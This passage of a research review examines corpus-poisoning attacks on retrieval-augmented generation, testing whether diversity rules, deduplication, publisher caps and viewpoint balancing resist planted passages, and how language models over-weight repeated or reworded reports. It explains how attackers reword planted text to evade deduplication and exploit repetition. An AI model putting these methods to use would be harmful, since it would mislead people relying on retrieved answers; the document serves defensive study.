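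One question from the test shows how both approaches can fail. It required the articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours, a list of British awards, and on King George V. Plain ranking returned the lists for five years. MMR with λ = 0.5 kept the 1925 list and added articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath. Brouillette and colleagues think this is typical. The evidence for a question tends to lie close to it in the embedding space, so a rule that spreads the selection out replaces useful passages with loosely related ones.

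Standard measures of diversity do not reflect this loss. As λ fell, the average distance between the chosen passages rose while the share of needed articles fell. An operator who checked only the passages' diversity would conclude that retrieval had improved.

The change from harm to benefit came when between 0.12% and 0.30% of pairs were near-duplicates, or roughly 6 to 15 of the 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 passages. The researchers also created milder, more natural redundancy by cutting articles into overlapping windows, and found the same pattern with smaller gains. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims that mostly need one document each, neither MMR nor the researchers' own diversity rule made a significant difference at any level of redundancy added by copying.

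Because of these results, Brouillette and colleagues recommend diversifying only when a question needs it. They decide this with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct passages in a set. For a set of k passages, the score is 1 when all are copies and k when they have nothing in common. The system first takes the k most relevant passages and switches to MMR if their score is below the number of pieces of evidence the question requires. On the HotpotQA pools, this rule stayed within 0.7 points of plain ranking when redundancy was low and kept nearly all of MMR's advantage when it was high.

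The same rule leaves a serious gap in protection against poison. It never triggers on a question that needs only one piece of evidence, because the Vendi score cannot fall below 1. Many of the targets in poisoning studies are questions of this kind, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" On questions that need two pieces, the rule would catch only crude attacks. The three planted passages in the worked example have a Vendi score of about 1.2 when they are near-copies and about 2.3 when they are reworded to a similarity of 0.55, so the rule would catch the near-copies but accept the reworded set as sufficiently diverse.

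### Why other studies report gains

In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion about diversity. They asked a language model questions about 100 fictional events, which it could not answer from memory, and gave it one to five documents that all supported the correct answer. The documents were exact copies in one condition, a language model's paraphrases of a single document in another, and texts from different genres (news, social media, corporate text, encyclopedia entries and blogs) in the third.

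Copies and paraphrases made little difference, but documents from different genres raised the share of correct answers for all four readers. The table compares one document with five.

| Reader | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
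| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

The 8B reader, the only one rechecked, still improved on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's wording. Its share of correct answers rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres.

Ross and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety of genre, but much of it may simply come from having at least one document that the model handles well. In their results, averaged over the four models, 80.4% of answers were correct with one encyclopedia entry and 53.2% with one social media document. A set with all five genres always includes an encyclopedia entry. On a somewhat larger set of questions, a single encyclopedia entry worked nearly as well as five genres for the 8B model (84.6% correct against 87.8%) and better for the 12B model (82.4% against 80.1%).

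The genre study also tested diversity under much easier conditions than a real retriever faces. Ross and colleagues checked in advance that every document supported the right answer, so choosing varied documents could not bring in an irrelevant or false one. Brouillette and colleagues' rules had to choose varied passages from a pool where most of the dissimilar ones were useless. Because the genre study used only truthful documents, it offers no evidence about poison, and an attacker can write a false encyclopedia entry as easily as a false blog post.

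Studies of complete systems report gains too. *DF-RAG*, by Khan, Hong and colleagues, builds on MMR and sets the strength of diversification separately for each question. Brouillette and colleagues put the reported improvement at 4% to 10% in F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. They point out that the system cuts long texts into fixed-length windows, which makes its pools redundant. They attribute most of the disagreement in the literature to whether a study's pools are redundant or clean.

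Passages can also complement each other without being dissimilar. In *Beyond Independent Passages*, Ko, Jiang and Cheng (2025) append each promising passage to the question and search again for a passage that complements it. On HotpotQA, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by 4.3 points compared with taking the top two passages separately. When they trained both methods, the advantage shrank to about half a point. Flan-T5-large, a small and now old model, generated the answers. Searching this way also carries an extra poisoning risk that Ko and colleagues did not examine. If the first passage is planted, the second search uses the attacker's text as part of its query and may favour another planted passage.

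### Diversity rules under attack

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of textual diversity against poison, using MMR and cosine deduplication (near-duplicate removal by embedding similarity) on questions from Natural Questions. The attacker had again placed three reworded passages directly in the shortlist. The attack succeeded on 57.6% of exposed questions without a defence, and either diversity rule lowered that rate only slightly, to between 54.3% and 57.2%. Clean accuracy was 32.8% with no defence, and MMR reduced it to 30.7%. Deduplication left it unchanged, presumably because it seldom removed anything that mattered.

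This failure occurs partly because the planted passages are worded differently from one another, which keeps them below the cutoff for duplicates and reduces MMR's penalty, as the worked example showed.

The rest comes from how the reader responds to the passages that remain. In the controlled test described earlier, which used more than 500 questions in each of four runs, the first planted passage raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 48.4%, and two more added only 9.4 points. Deduplication keeps one passage from each group of copies, so even if it had worked perfectly and cut every group of three to one, the attack would probably still have succeeded about 48% of the time.

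Another experiment in the same study comes close to testing this prediction. Li and colleagues' detector looks for a suspicious cluster among the retrieved passages and normally removes all of it. In one variant, they kept the cluster's most central passage and removed the rest, which amounts to deduplication. The attack then succeeded on 48.8% of exposed questions.

Random deletion did slightly better than keeping one passage per cluster. Removing about half of the retrieved passages at random brought the attack success rate to 46.9%, because in about a fifth of attacks it removed every planted passage. Clean accuracy fell to 24.6%, which makes random deletion impractical as a defence, but the comparison indicates that protecting this reader requires removing every planted passage from the context.

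The result may be less discouraging for reader models that are more sensitive to the number of planted passages, as PaLM 2 was in the PoisonedRAG experiments. The attack's success rate there was 36 points lower with one planted passage in the context than with three. Li and colleagues' main reader has only 7 billion parameters, and they did not run the MMR test on a large current model.

Deduplication does not affect an attacker who plants only one document, since there are no copies to remove. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that defences relying on similarities among several planted documents can fall short against a single one.

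### Capping publishers

None of the studies cited here tests a publisher cap or viewpoint-balanced retrieval against planted passages. A cap is hard to study with the usual test collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, because their passages come from Wikipedia. A limit of one passage per site would leave the model with only one passage. A company's internal files present the same problem unless the operator treats each author or department as a separate publisher.

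The limit on how many retrieved passages can be poisoned follows from counting, so it needs no experiment. With k = 5 and Google's usual limit of two results per site, an attacker needs two sites to supply a majority of the passages, or three if the limit is one result per site. How hard it is to get those sites depends on provenance and cost.

The effect of a per-site cap on the answers is uncertain and can only be guessed from the occupancy figures. With PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time when one of the five retrieved passages was planted and 76% when two were. Against an attacker with one site, a limit of one passage would therefore be much better than a limit of two. For Li and colleagues' reader, the corresponding rates were 48.4% and 54.3%, so the choice would hardly matter.

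A cap can also exclude passages needed to answer clean questions, because a site with real expertise may hold several of them. Google's exception covers this case. HotpotQA is an extreme example because each question draws on two Wikipedia articles, so a limit of one passage per site would make it impossible to retrieve all the evidence for any question.

### Balancing viewpoints

Selecting passages with different wording doesn't ensure a balance of viewpoints. Brouillette and colleagues tested retrieval on ArguAna, a collection in which the task is to find the best counterargument to a given argument. Plain ranking scored 38.3 out of 100, and MMR with λ = 0.5 scored 0.2. A counterargument discusses the same matter in similar terms, so its embedding is very close to that of the original argument, and a rule that favors distant texts excludes it.

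To balance viewpoints, a system must first identify them. On a factual question, it can have a language model extract an answer from each candidate passage. The system then groups the passages by answer and divides the places among the groups, for instance with the intent-aware formula.

Selecting the same number of passages for each answer can prevent planted passages from outnumbering those that give the true answer. Suppose the top five passages for the question about OpenAI include three naming Tim Cook and two naming Sam Altman. If the system takes two passages for each answer, the attacker loses the majority, even if the planted passages are worded differently, because the system groups them by answer. Planting ten more passages for Tim Cook would not change this. If plain ranking had filled all five places with planted passages, balancing would still put the correct answer in the context,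 provided it was in the pool.

The same rule helps an attacker whose passage would otherwise have ranked too low. If one planted passage with a relevance of only 0.60 joins the three clean passages of the worked example, plain ranking leaves it out, and so does MMR with λ = 0.5. The intent-aware formula with equal weights picks the best clean passage first. The planted passage then adds 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, while the next clean one adds 0.08. The planted passage therefore takes second place, because no other passage supports its false answer.

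This trade-off is unfavorable to the defender with Li and colleagues' reader. Reducing three planted passages to one lowers the attack success rate by 9.4 points, while introducing one where there was none raises it by 42.0. Balancing would have to make that reduction in between four and five questions to offset each question it newly exposes. The trade-off is better with PaLM 2, where the defender would gain 36 points from each reduction and lose at most 48 from each new exposure, so three reductions would offset about two new exposures.

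Which case is more common depends on how easily planted passages already reach the reader. When Li and colleagues placed them directly in the shortlist, all three reached the reader on 52.9% of questions and none did on only 5.9%. Balancing might lower the attack's overall success rate by about 5 points through rescues and raise it by at most 2.5 through new exposures. When the passages had to get through keyword search, all three reached the reader on 19.9% of questions and none did on 23.4%. Rescues would then lower the success rate by only about 2 points, and new exposures could raise it by up to 10, although many of the missing passages probably never reached the shortlist, so balancing could not help them. These are rough estimates from one small reader, but they suggest that balancing is most useful where an attacker already dominates retrieval and may be harmful where ordinary ranking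 works fairly well.

Giving each viewpoint equal weight also helps an attacker who only wants to obscure the truth. The attacker can plant several different wrong answers, each of which counts as a viewpoint. If the pool held one correct answer and three wrong ones, and each got one place, the selection would contain one true passage and three false ones.

Viewpoint balancing works better for contested questions. If the question is whether a city should introduce a congestion charge, the operator can fix the positions in advance as for and against. An attacker who floods the corpus with articles against the charge then competes only for the places on that side, and cannot add a third position. The attacker can still plant a weak case for the charge, so that the reader receives both sides but only one good argument. Position labels don't capture the quality of arguments, so the system would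 have to judge quality separately to keep the weak case out.

On factual questions, much depends on the weights w(a). Equal weights give a fringe answer as much weight as a well-supported one. Weighting answers by their number of passages avoids this, but then an attacker can promote a false answer by planting more passages, which balancing was meant to prevent. Weighting by number of publishers forces the attacker to acquire more sites, but a widely reprinted error still counts as if it had many sources. An answer's weight should depend on how many separate origins support it.

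## When several sources count as independent evidence

Two reports support an answer more strongly than one only if they could have gone wrong separately. In the battery example, the six reprints would have repeated the twenty-hour figure even if it was false, but the laboratory could have measured fifteen hours.

### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes this exact with likelihood ratios. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two sources endorsing it. Learning that both endorse it multiplies the odds on H by

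P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

The left-hand ratio is the weight of X's report alone, and the right-hand ratio is what Y's report adds. If Y is as likely to agree with X when the claim is false as when it is true, the right-hand ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. Examples are a follower who believes everything a guru teaches and a person who repeats 40% of the rumours they hear without checking any.

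A follower who believes the same things as a guru is exactly as reliable as the guru. Likewise, a site that reprints an accurate news agency's stories is as accurate as the agency. A good track record therefore does not show that a source adds evidence to what the system already has.

A source can add evidence without being fully independent of the others. A reporter who reads a rival's story and then calls the laboratory has a chance to catch any mistake in it, and Goldman's analysis requires only this partial independence. Frequent agreement is not in itself a sign of copying, because two accurate sources will usually both match the facts and therefore each other. Their independence depends on whether they would make the same errors.

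Sources may lack independence even if none has read the others. The Condorcet jury theorem states that a majority of independent jurors, each more likely right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that when jurors share one body of evidence, the majority's chance of being right approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared theories and saw the same apparently safe bank balance sheets. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, conclude that the kind of independence a group has depends on the causal network through which its members formed their opinions. For retrieved passages, that network is the history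 of how each was written, which the text may not show.

### What six reports are worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each report is right with probability 0.65. One report raises the probability of the answer it gives to 0.65. Three independent reports that agree raise it to

0.65³ / (0.65³ + 0.35³) ≈ 0.865

Three exact copies leave it at 0.65. A system that mistook ten copies for ten independent reports would arrive at 0.998.

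Most real cases lie between copying and independence. For numerical estimates, such as measurements of battery life, a standard formula covers the range. Let k reports have errors with the same variance v, and let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ. The average of the reports then has an error variance of v[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k. The average of n independent reports has an error variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reports:

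n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, this number measures all the information in the reports, not just the accuracy of their average. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this case in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can contribute "tend to be remarkably low".

| Error correlation ρ | Six reports | 100 reports | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
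|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even weakly correlated sources count as only a limited number of independent ones, however many there are. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that when repeated scientific trials have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent trials is about ten, whether there are 100 trials or 1,000.

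The formula is only an approximation when reports choose between two answers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated that case exactly in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their model, a source has one reading of the truth, which may be wrong, and each of its reports may also misstate that reading. They measure dependence as the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another is, and keep every report's reliability at 0.65. The table shows what three agreeing reports from one source are worth as evidence. Its probabilities follow from the paper's weights, assuming both answers start out equally likely.

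| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Probability of the answer | Worth by the normal-error formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.865 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

At a dependence of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much evidence as an independent one would, and the third adds less than a fifth. The normal-error formula somewhat overstates the value of additional reports at intermediate levels of dependence, but it correctly shows that the first report from a source provides most of the evidence available from that source.

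### Sybil extensions and the limit of one document

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines the case in which a further report adds nothing at all. If R is the set of reports already admitted, Z the new one and Θ the truth, then Z is a Sybil extension when

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R.

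An honest reprint of an admitted article is a Sybil extension, even though the name suggests an impostor. Whether a page is an extension also depends on what the system has already admitted. Any one of the six battery pages may be informative if it arrives first, and the other five are then extensions. A language model's paraphrase of an admitted article is a less certain case, because the model may use something it learned in training to correct or add to the text.

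Reports with one origin can still differ in what they get out of it. Suppose a document estimates some quantity with an error of variance σ², and m readers each extract the figure with a further error of variance ν². If the readers' errors are independent, the best combined estimate has a precision (one divided by its error variance) of

1 / (σ² + ν²/m)

Adding readers shrinks the second term because their misreadings average out, but it doesn't remove the document's own error, so the precision never exceeds 1/σ². If the readers tend to misread in the same way, with correlation γ between their misreadings, this limit drops to 1/(σ² + γν²). This is the effective-number formula again, where ρ is the share of error variance that the reports have in common.

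Bara measured these quantities by having a small language model read invented company memos and work out each company's revenue. The document's error made up about a third of the total error variance. If the model's misreadings had been independent, unlimited readings of one memo would have been worth about three independent reports. But their correlation was 0.72, which lowers the limit to about 1.2.

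A calculation that treated readings of the same memo as independent became badly overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32. The number of reports was not the problem, because with 16 readings of 16 separate memos the intervals contained the true revenue 93% of the time. The experiment used one model and one kind of synthetic document, so the figure of 1.2 may not hold elsewhere. But many sites now use language models to summarise the same announcements, and their summaries are likely to share misreadings too.

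### Different wording and separate origins

Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can give the right weight to both copied and independent agreement, because wording and origin can vary separately. Suppose two identical reports each have a reliability of 0.65. The answer they give has a probability of 0.65 if one is a copy of the other, and about 0.775 if they are independent. The rule must give the same output in both cases, so it will be off by 0.06 or more in at least one of them. Similarity can still be a useful clue to copying, but it does not prove it.

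Bara varied wording and origin separately to show how far similar wording can mislead as a clue to shared origin. Each group of four reports came from either one memo or four, and a program then added explanations written in similar or dissimilar styles. A deduplication method grouped the reports by the embeddings of these explanations. Changing the style changed the average number of groups by 1.43, while going from one memo to four changed it by only 0.04. At every similarity cutoff Bara tried, the method either separated at least 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo or merged at least 85% of the pairs that came from different memos.

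The small effect of origin was largely built into the test, since the program chose the explanations without looking at the memos. The result therefore does not show how often deduplication fails on ordinary text, but an attacker can create the same situation by rewording planted passages. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they mistake varied wording for separate origins.

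### Counting each source once

A common way to avoid double counting is to count each source once, however many reports it has produced. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. Mistaking a relayed report for a new observation can lead to counting the same evidence twice, and the opposite mistake can lead to discarding new evidence.

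Shao and colleagues calculated how much each error reduces accuracy for two sources with three reports each. The table gives the average squared difference between each rule's probability and the correct one. One version of the rule keeps a source's earliest report, and another takes the majority of its three.

| Dependence within a source | Count every report | Keep the earliest | Take the majority |
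|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Counting reports from the same source once is exact when they are copies, but it loses information when their errors are partly independent. At zero dependence, keeping only the earliest report typically puts the probability off by about 0.21 (the square root of 0.0447). Much of that error comes from the choice of report rather than from the limit of one vote. Letting the majority of the reports decide the single vote is more accurate at every level of dependence short of full copying, and at a dependence of 0.3 it is already more accurate than counting every report.

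An attacker can increase one of these two errors by publishing more copies. Counting every copy makes the system more confident with each one, and copies are what an attacker can produce most easily. Counting once leaves the system less confident than it could be, but additional copies don't increase that error. Counting once is therefore a sensible precaution even where it wastes some genuine evidence. If the rule counts only the earliest report, though, whoever gets a report in first decides that source's vote.

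All of this assumes that the sources are independent. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) study how to use several sources when the reliability of each is known but the correlation between them could be anything. When there are two possible states of the world and two actions to choose from, following the single best source and ignoring the others gives the best guaranteed result.

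Their example is a treatment that helps patients with Covid and harms patients with flu. Deciding whether to treat based on cough alone guarantees an average benefit of 8.5, deciding based on fever alone guarantees 6.5, and no rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. Learning that the sources share an origin does not help, because a common origin could produce any pattern of correlation.

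Taken literally, the result implies that a system should answer a yes-or-no question from its most reliable source alone. This strategy guards against every possible correlation between sources, and a system that knows something about how its sources work can do better. With more than two actions, the best strategy may also use several sources, each for the comparison between actions it is best at. And a system that relies on one source fails completely if an attacker controls that source.

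### When an attacker writes the reports

The formulas so far assume that every report is an honest attempt at the truth that sometimes fails. An attacker chooses what a planted report states, so the report has no fixed reliability to put into a formula. The sources' past errors are also little help in estimating ρ. One party could run six sites that publish accurate, separately written news for a year, then post the same false answer to one question on all of them. An analyst who estimated ρ from the sites' earlier errors would find it low, but for that question it would be 1.

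Agreement among sources is much weaker evidence if there is even a small chance that one attacker controls them all. If six independent reports, each with a reliability of 0.65, give the same answer, that answer is 97.6% likely to be right. If there is a 1% chance that one attacker controls all six sources and is using them to promote a wrong answer, the probability falls to 86%. If that chance is 10%, the probability falls to 40%.

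Adding sources protects the answer only if it also makes it less likely that one attacker controls them all. With twelve agreeing reports and a 1% chance of such control, the probability that the reports are correct is only 36%, because twelve honest sources of such modest reliability would seldom all agree. With more reliable sources, honest agreement would be more common and the probability would drop less.

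*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) assumes that some experts mislead deliberately rather than make honest errors. These adversaries know the truth, see everyone else's reports and collude. If there are at most k of them, the best way to combine yes-or-no reports, judged by absolute error, is to drop the k highest and k lowest and average the rest.

Suppose four honest reports name Sam Altman, while one honest report and two planted ones name Tim Cook. Dropping two reports from each side leaves two for Altman and one for Cook. The method needs a limit on the number of adversaries rather than an estimate of ρ, and it is optimal only while the adversaries' share of the reports stays below a threshold that depends on how informative the honest reports are. The guaranteed loss depends on that share, not on the number of adversaries.

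As with a publisher cap, the limit has to apply to separately controlled sources, and Guo and Kong's theorem doesn't provide a way to identify them. Records of derivation can show that two reports share a document, but as Bara notes, they cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded. An attacker can also falsify the records or create a separate "original" document for each line of derivation. The more weight a system gives to independent origins, the more an attacker gains by faking them. The protection gained from counting sources therefore depends on establishing their origin by means that are harder to fake than a domain name or a change of wording.

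## How language models weigh agreeing and copied reports

A reader model usually receives the text of its passages, perhaps with a title or site name, but no record of where they came from. It has to produce an answer even when the passages conflict. An attacker would gain nothing by repeating a claim if the model counted each separate origin only once, but experiments from 2026 indicate that many models don't do this. Depending on the model, a claim gains weight when its source looks reputable, when more passages repeat it, when those passages name different outlets, or when their wording differs, and an attacker can create all of these conditions.

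### Reputation and repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters choose between conflicting sources. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one of the two values. Because everything was fictional, the models could not answer from their training data. The researchers first recorded the probability of each answer with no sources named. They then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media accounts and measured how much the probabilities changed.

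All 13 models favoured a value with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. The researchers set one government table against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference |
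|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, the models kept to the government's version. Repeating the table therefore had almost the same effect with one account as with two, while adding a second account had little effect unless the table appeared twice. These models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

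Schuster and colleagues then added an instruction to check which sources support each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. The instruction weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers took Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, and trained a copy of it to match the original's answers. On prompts without repetition, the copy had to give the same probabilities as the original. On prompts with one table repeated, it had to give the probabilities that the original gave *without* the repetition. The quantity to minimise was

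0.2 · D(original, no repeat ‖ copy, no repeat) + 0.8 · D(original, no repeat ‖ copy, repeat)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The training prompts used newspapers and individuals, and the test prompts used government agencies and social media accounts, which the copy had not met in training.

The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim that contradicted a government table from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table when nothing was repeated. For a repeated social media claim, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

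This is a large improvement, but in a very simple, controlled setting. The repeated tables were exact copies, so the result does not show how the trained model would handle reworded prose. The training also teaches the model to disregard the second of two identical tables, even if they came from two offices that had each checked the date of birth. All 13 models are small or older by late 2026 standards.

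A preference for reputable sources protects the answer only if the attribution is genuine. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave open models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer. All nine models adopted the wrong answer more often when the user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user wrote that they believed it, with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. Nothing in the prompt proved that there was a calculator. Models could likewise be more likely to accept a planted passage if it cites a ministry.

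### Copies, outlets and wording

Metales and colleagues varied copying, outlet names and wording separately. They used 320 claims in four equal groups: lies about invented people, truths about invented people, false versions of well-known facts and legitimate updates of such facts. Four models judged whether each claim was true. Two were small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and the 14-billion-parameter phi4, and two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The table gives the share of lies about invented people that each model accepted. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of these lies.

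| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The judges responded differently to agreeing and copied reports. Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets, since copies from a single outlet had no effect. Phi4 responded to both repetition and the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so further reports could add little.

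Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to treating copies as one source. It answered "True" for 64% of the lies after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference small enough to be chance. Three differently worded reports raised the rate to 100%, significantly higher than with the copies. The contrast was sharper when the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, with Pro answering "True" for 11% of the lies after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

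A model can reasonably give some weight to differences in wording, because separately researched reports usually differ in wording. But nothing in these prompts showed that the reports had been researched separately.

A model's knowledge from training limits the effect. Pro accepted false versions of well-known facts 6% of the time with no report, 16% with three copies of a report, and 31% with three differently worded versions. The rates for legitimate updates were 6%, 11% and 41%, so the resistance that protects the model from false claims also makes it reject accurate new information.

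A model's prior knowledge can also help an attacker. Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's answers to find its most common wrong answer to each problem, then suggested that answer to the model. Gemma 4 31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. An attacker who picks a mistake the model already tends to make may not need to repeat it much.

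In the experiment on news claims, Metales and colleagues attributed three identical copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News. Phi4's acceptance rate was 55% and Pro's was 50%, both lower than with invented outlets. Identical text from three rival organisations may itself have made the models less likely to accept a claim. Reputation did help models choose between two conflicting values in the study of government and social media sources, but the news experiment had no competing claims.

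### Paraphrases compared with separate documents

Three wordings of one claim persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that experiment did not compare them with separate documents. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) makes this comparison using GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that take one side or the other. A model first answered without documents. Naphade then added up to ten documents that opposed its answer and recorded whether the answer changed. The added documents were either all different or all paraphrases of a single document, written by a language model.

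| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in all four models, but more of them were needed to change an answer. Among the answers that changed, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents changed more answers when there were few of them, and paraphrases changed more as the number grew.

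The size of the advantage is uncertain. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents per side, but a model can write any number of paraphrases, so the paraphrased sets may often have been larger. Rewriting may also have made muddled web excerpts clearer. It is safer to conclude that these models, all small or since superseded, gave no visible extra weight to separate documents over one document reworded.

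This is compatible with the genre study by Ross and colleagues, in which extra copies and paraphrases barely affected accuracy. The models in that study only had to find an answer that every document supported, whereas Naphade's models had to decide whether to abandon an answer they had already given.

When the context began with one document on each side, the models changed their answers less often and paraphrases had less influence. In that setting, different documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, although some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in certain cases. A passage that contradicts the planted claim can therefore reduce what the attacker gains from repetition. This is a reason to include diverse viewpoints, regardless of how many passages each side has.

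Two apparent safeguards did little. Asking the models to reason step by step moved their average probabilities by less than half a percentage point. Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then checked by removing each in turn. The model named the right document on only 26% of questions, so an operator cannot rely on the model's account of which passages influenced it.

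Models seem to discount word-for-word repetition more easily than other kinds. In one of Kawada and Kellis's tests, a calculator's wrong result appeared one, two, four or eight times. For Llama 3.1 70B, a single message raised the log-odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by 19.0, and eight identical messages raised them by 17.8. A second message of a different kind added to the effect of the first, though less than it would have added alone. The study tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the repetitions were tool outputs, so retrieved passages may have a different effect.

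### Telling the model that reports share a source

If models cannot work out a passage's origin, the system could state it in the prompt. Metales and colleagues added a note saying that all the copies were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. For the differently worded reports, the note called them rewrites of one story. The table again gives the share of lies about invented people that each judge accepted.

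| Judge | Three copies | Three copies with note | Three wordings | Three wordings with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

Only Pro responded consistently to the notes. Flash responded to the note on copies, more strongly with ten copies (20% accepted) than with three, but hardly responded to the note on rewrites. The note on copies made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2.

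The note worked as a general warning to Pro, but even Pro did not use it to count sources. If it had, its acceptance rate would have returned to around 64%, the rate for a single report. Instead, it fell to zero, and Pro also rejected every true claim about invented people. A false note that the copies were independent had no significant effect on any judge, so an attacker gains little from claiming independence. Wrongly labelling honest reports as copies could do more damage, because it might lead a model like Pro to reject true information.

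### What a count-once instruction does

Shao and colleagues tested whether models can weigh dependent reports correctly when the prompt contains everything they need. Theirs is the only experiment in this section on leading models of late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They also gave the same test to two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

The 2,976 constructed yes-or-no cases followed the set-up described earlier, with two sources, three reports from each and a reliability of 65%. Each prompt gave the starting probability, the reliability, how strongly a source's reports depended on one another and which source each report came from, so every case had one exactly correct probability. The models answered each case once without special instructions and once with an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source.

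Without the instruction, Opus and Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. With it, they followed the rule in every case, and their estimates became less accurate whenever a source's later reports contained new information.

The instruction to keep only the first report from each source can make answers worse even when a model follows it perfectly, and it can't help a model that was already correct. Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely and all six reports err independently. The first source reports no, yes, yes, and the second reports yes, yes, yes. Five reports against one give "yes" a probability of 92%. Following the instruction discards four useful reports and keeps one "no" and one "yes", which cancel out and leave the probability at 50%.

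The next table gives the average squared distance from the correct probability.

| Dependence within a source | Opus and Sol, no instruction | Opus and Sol, count once | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
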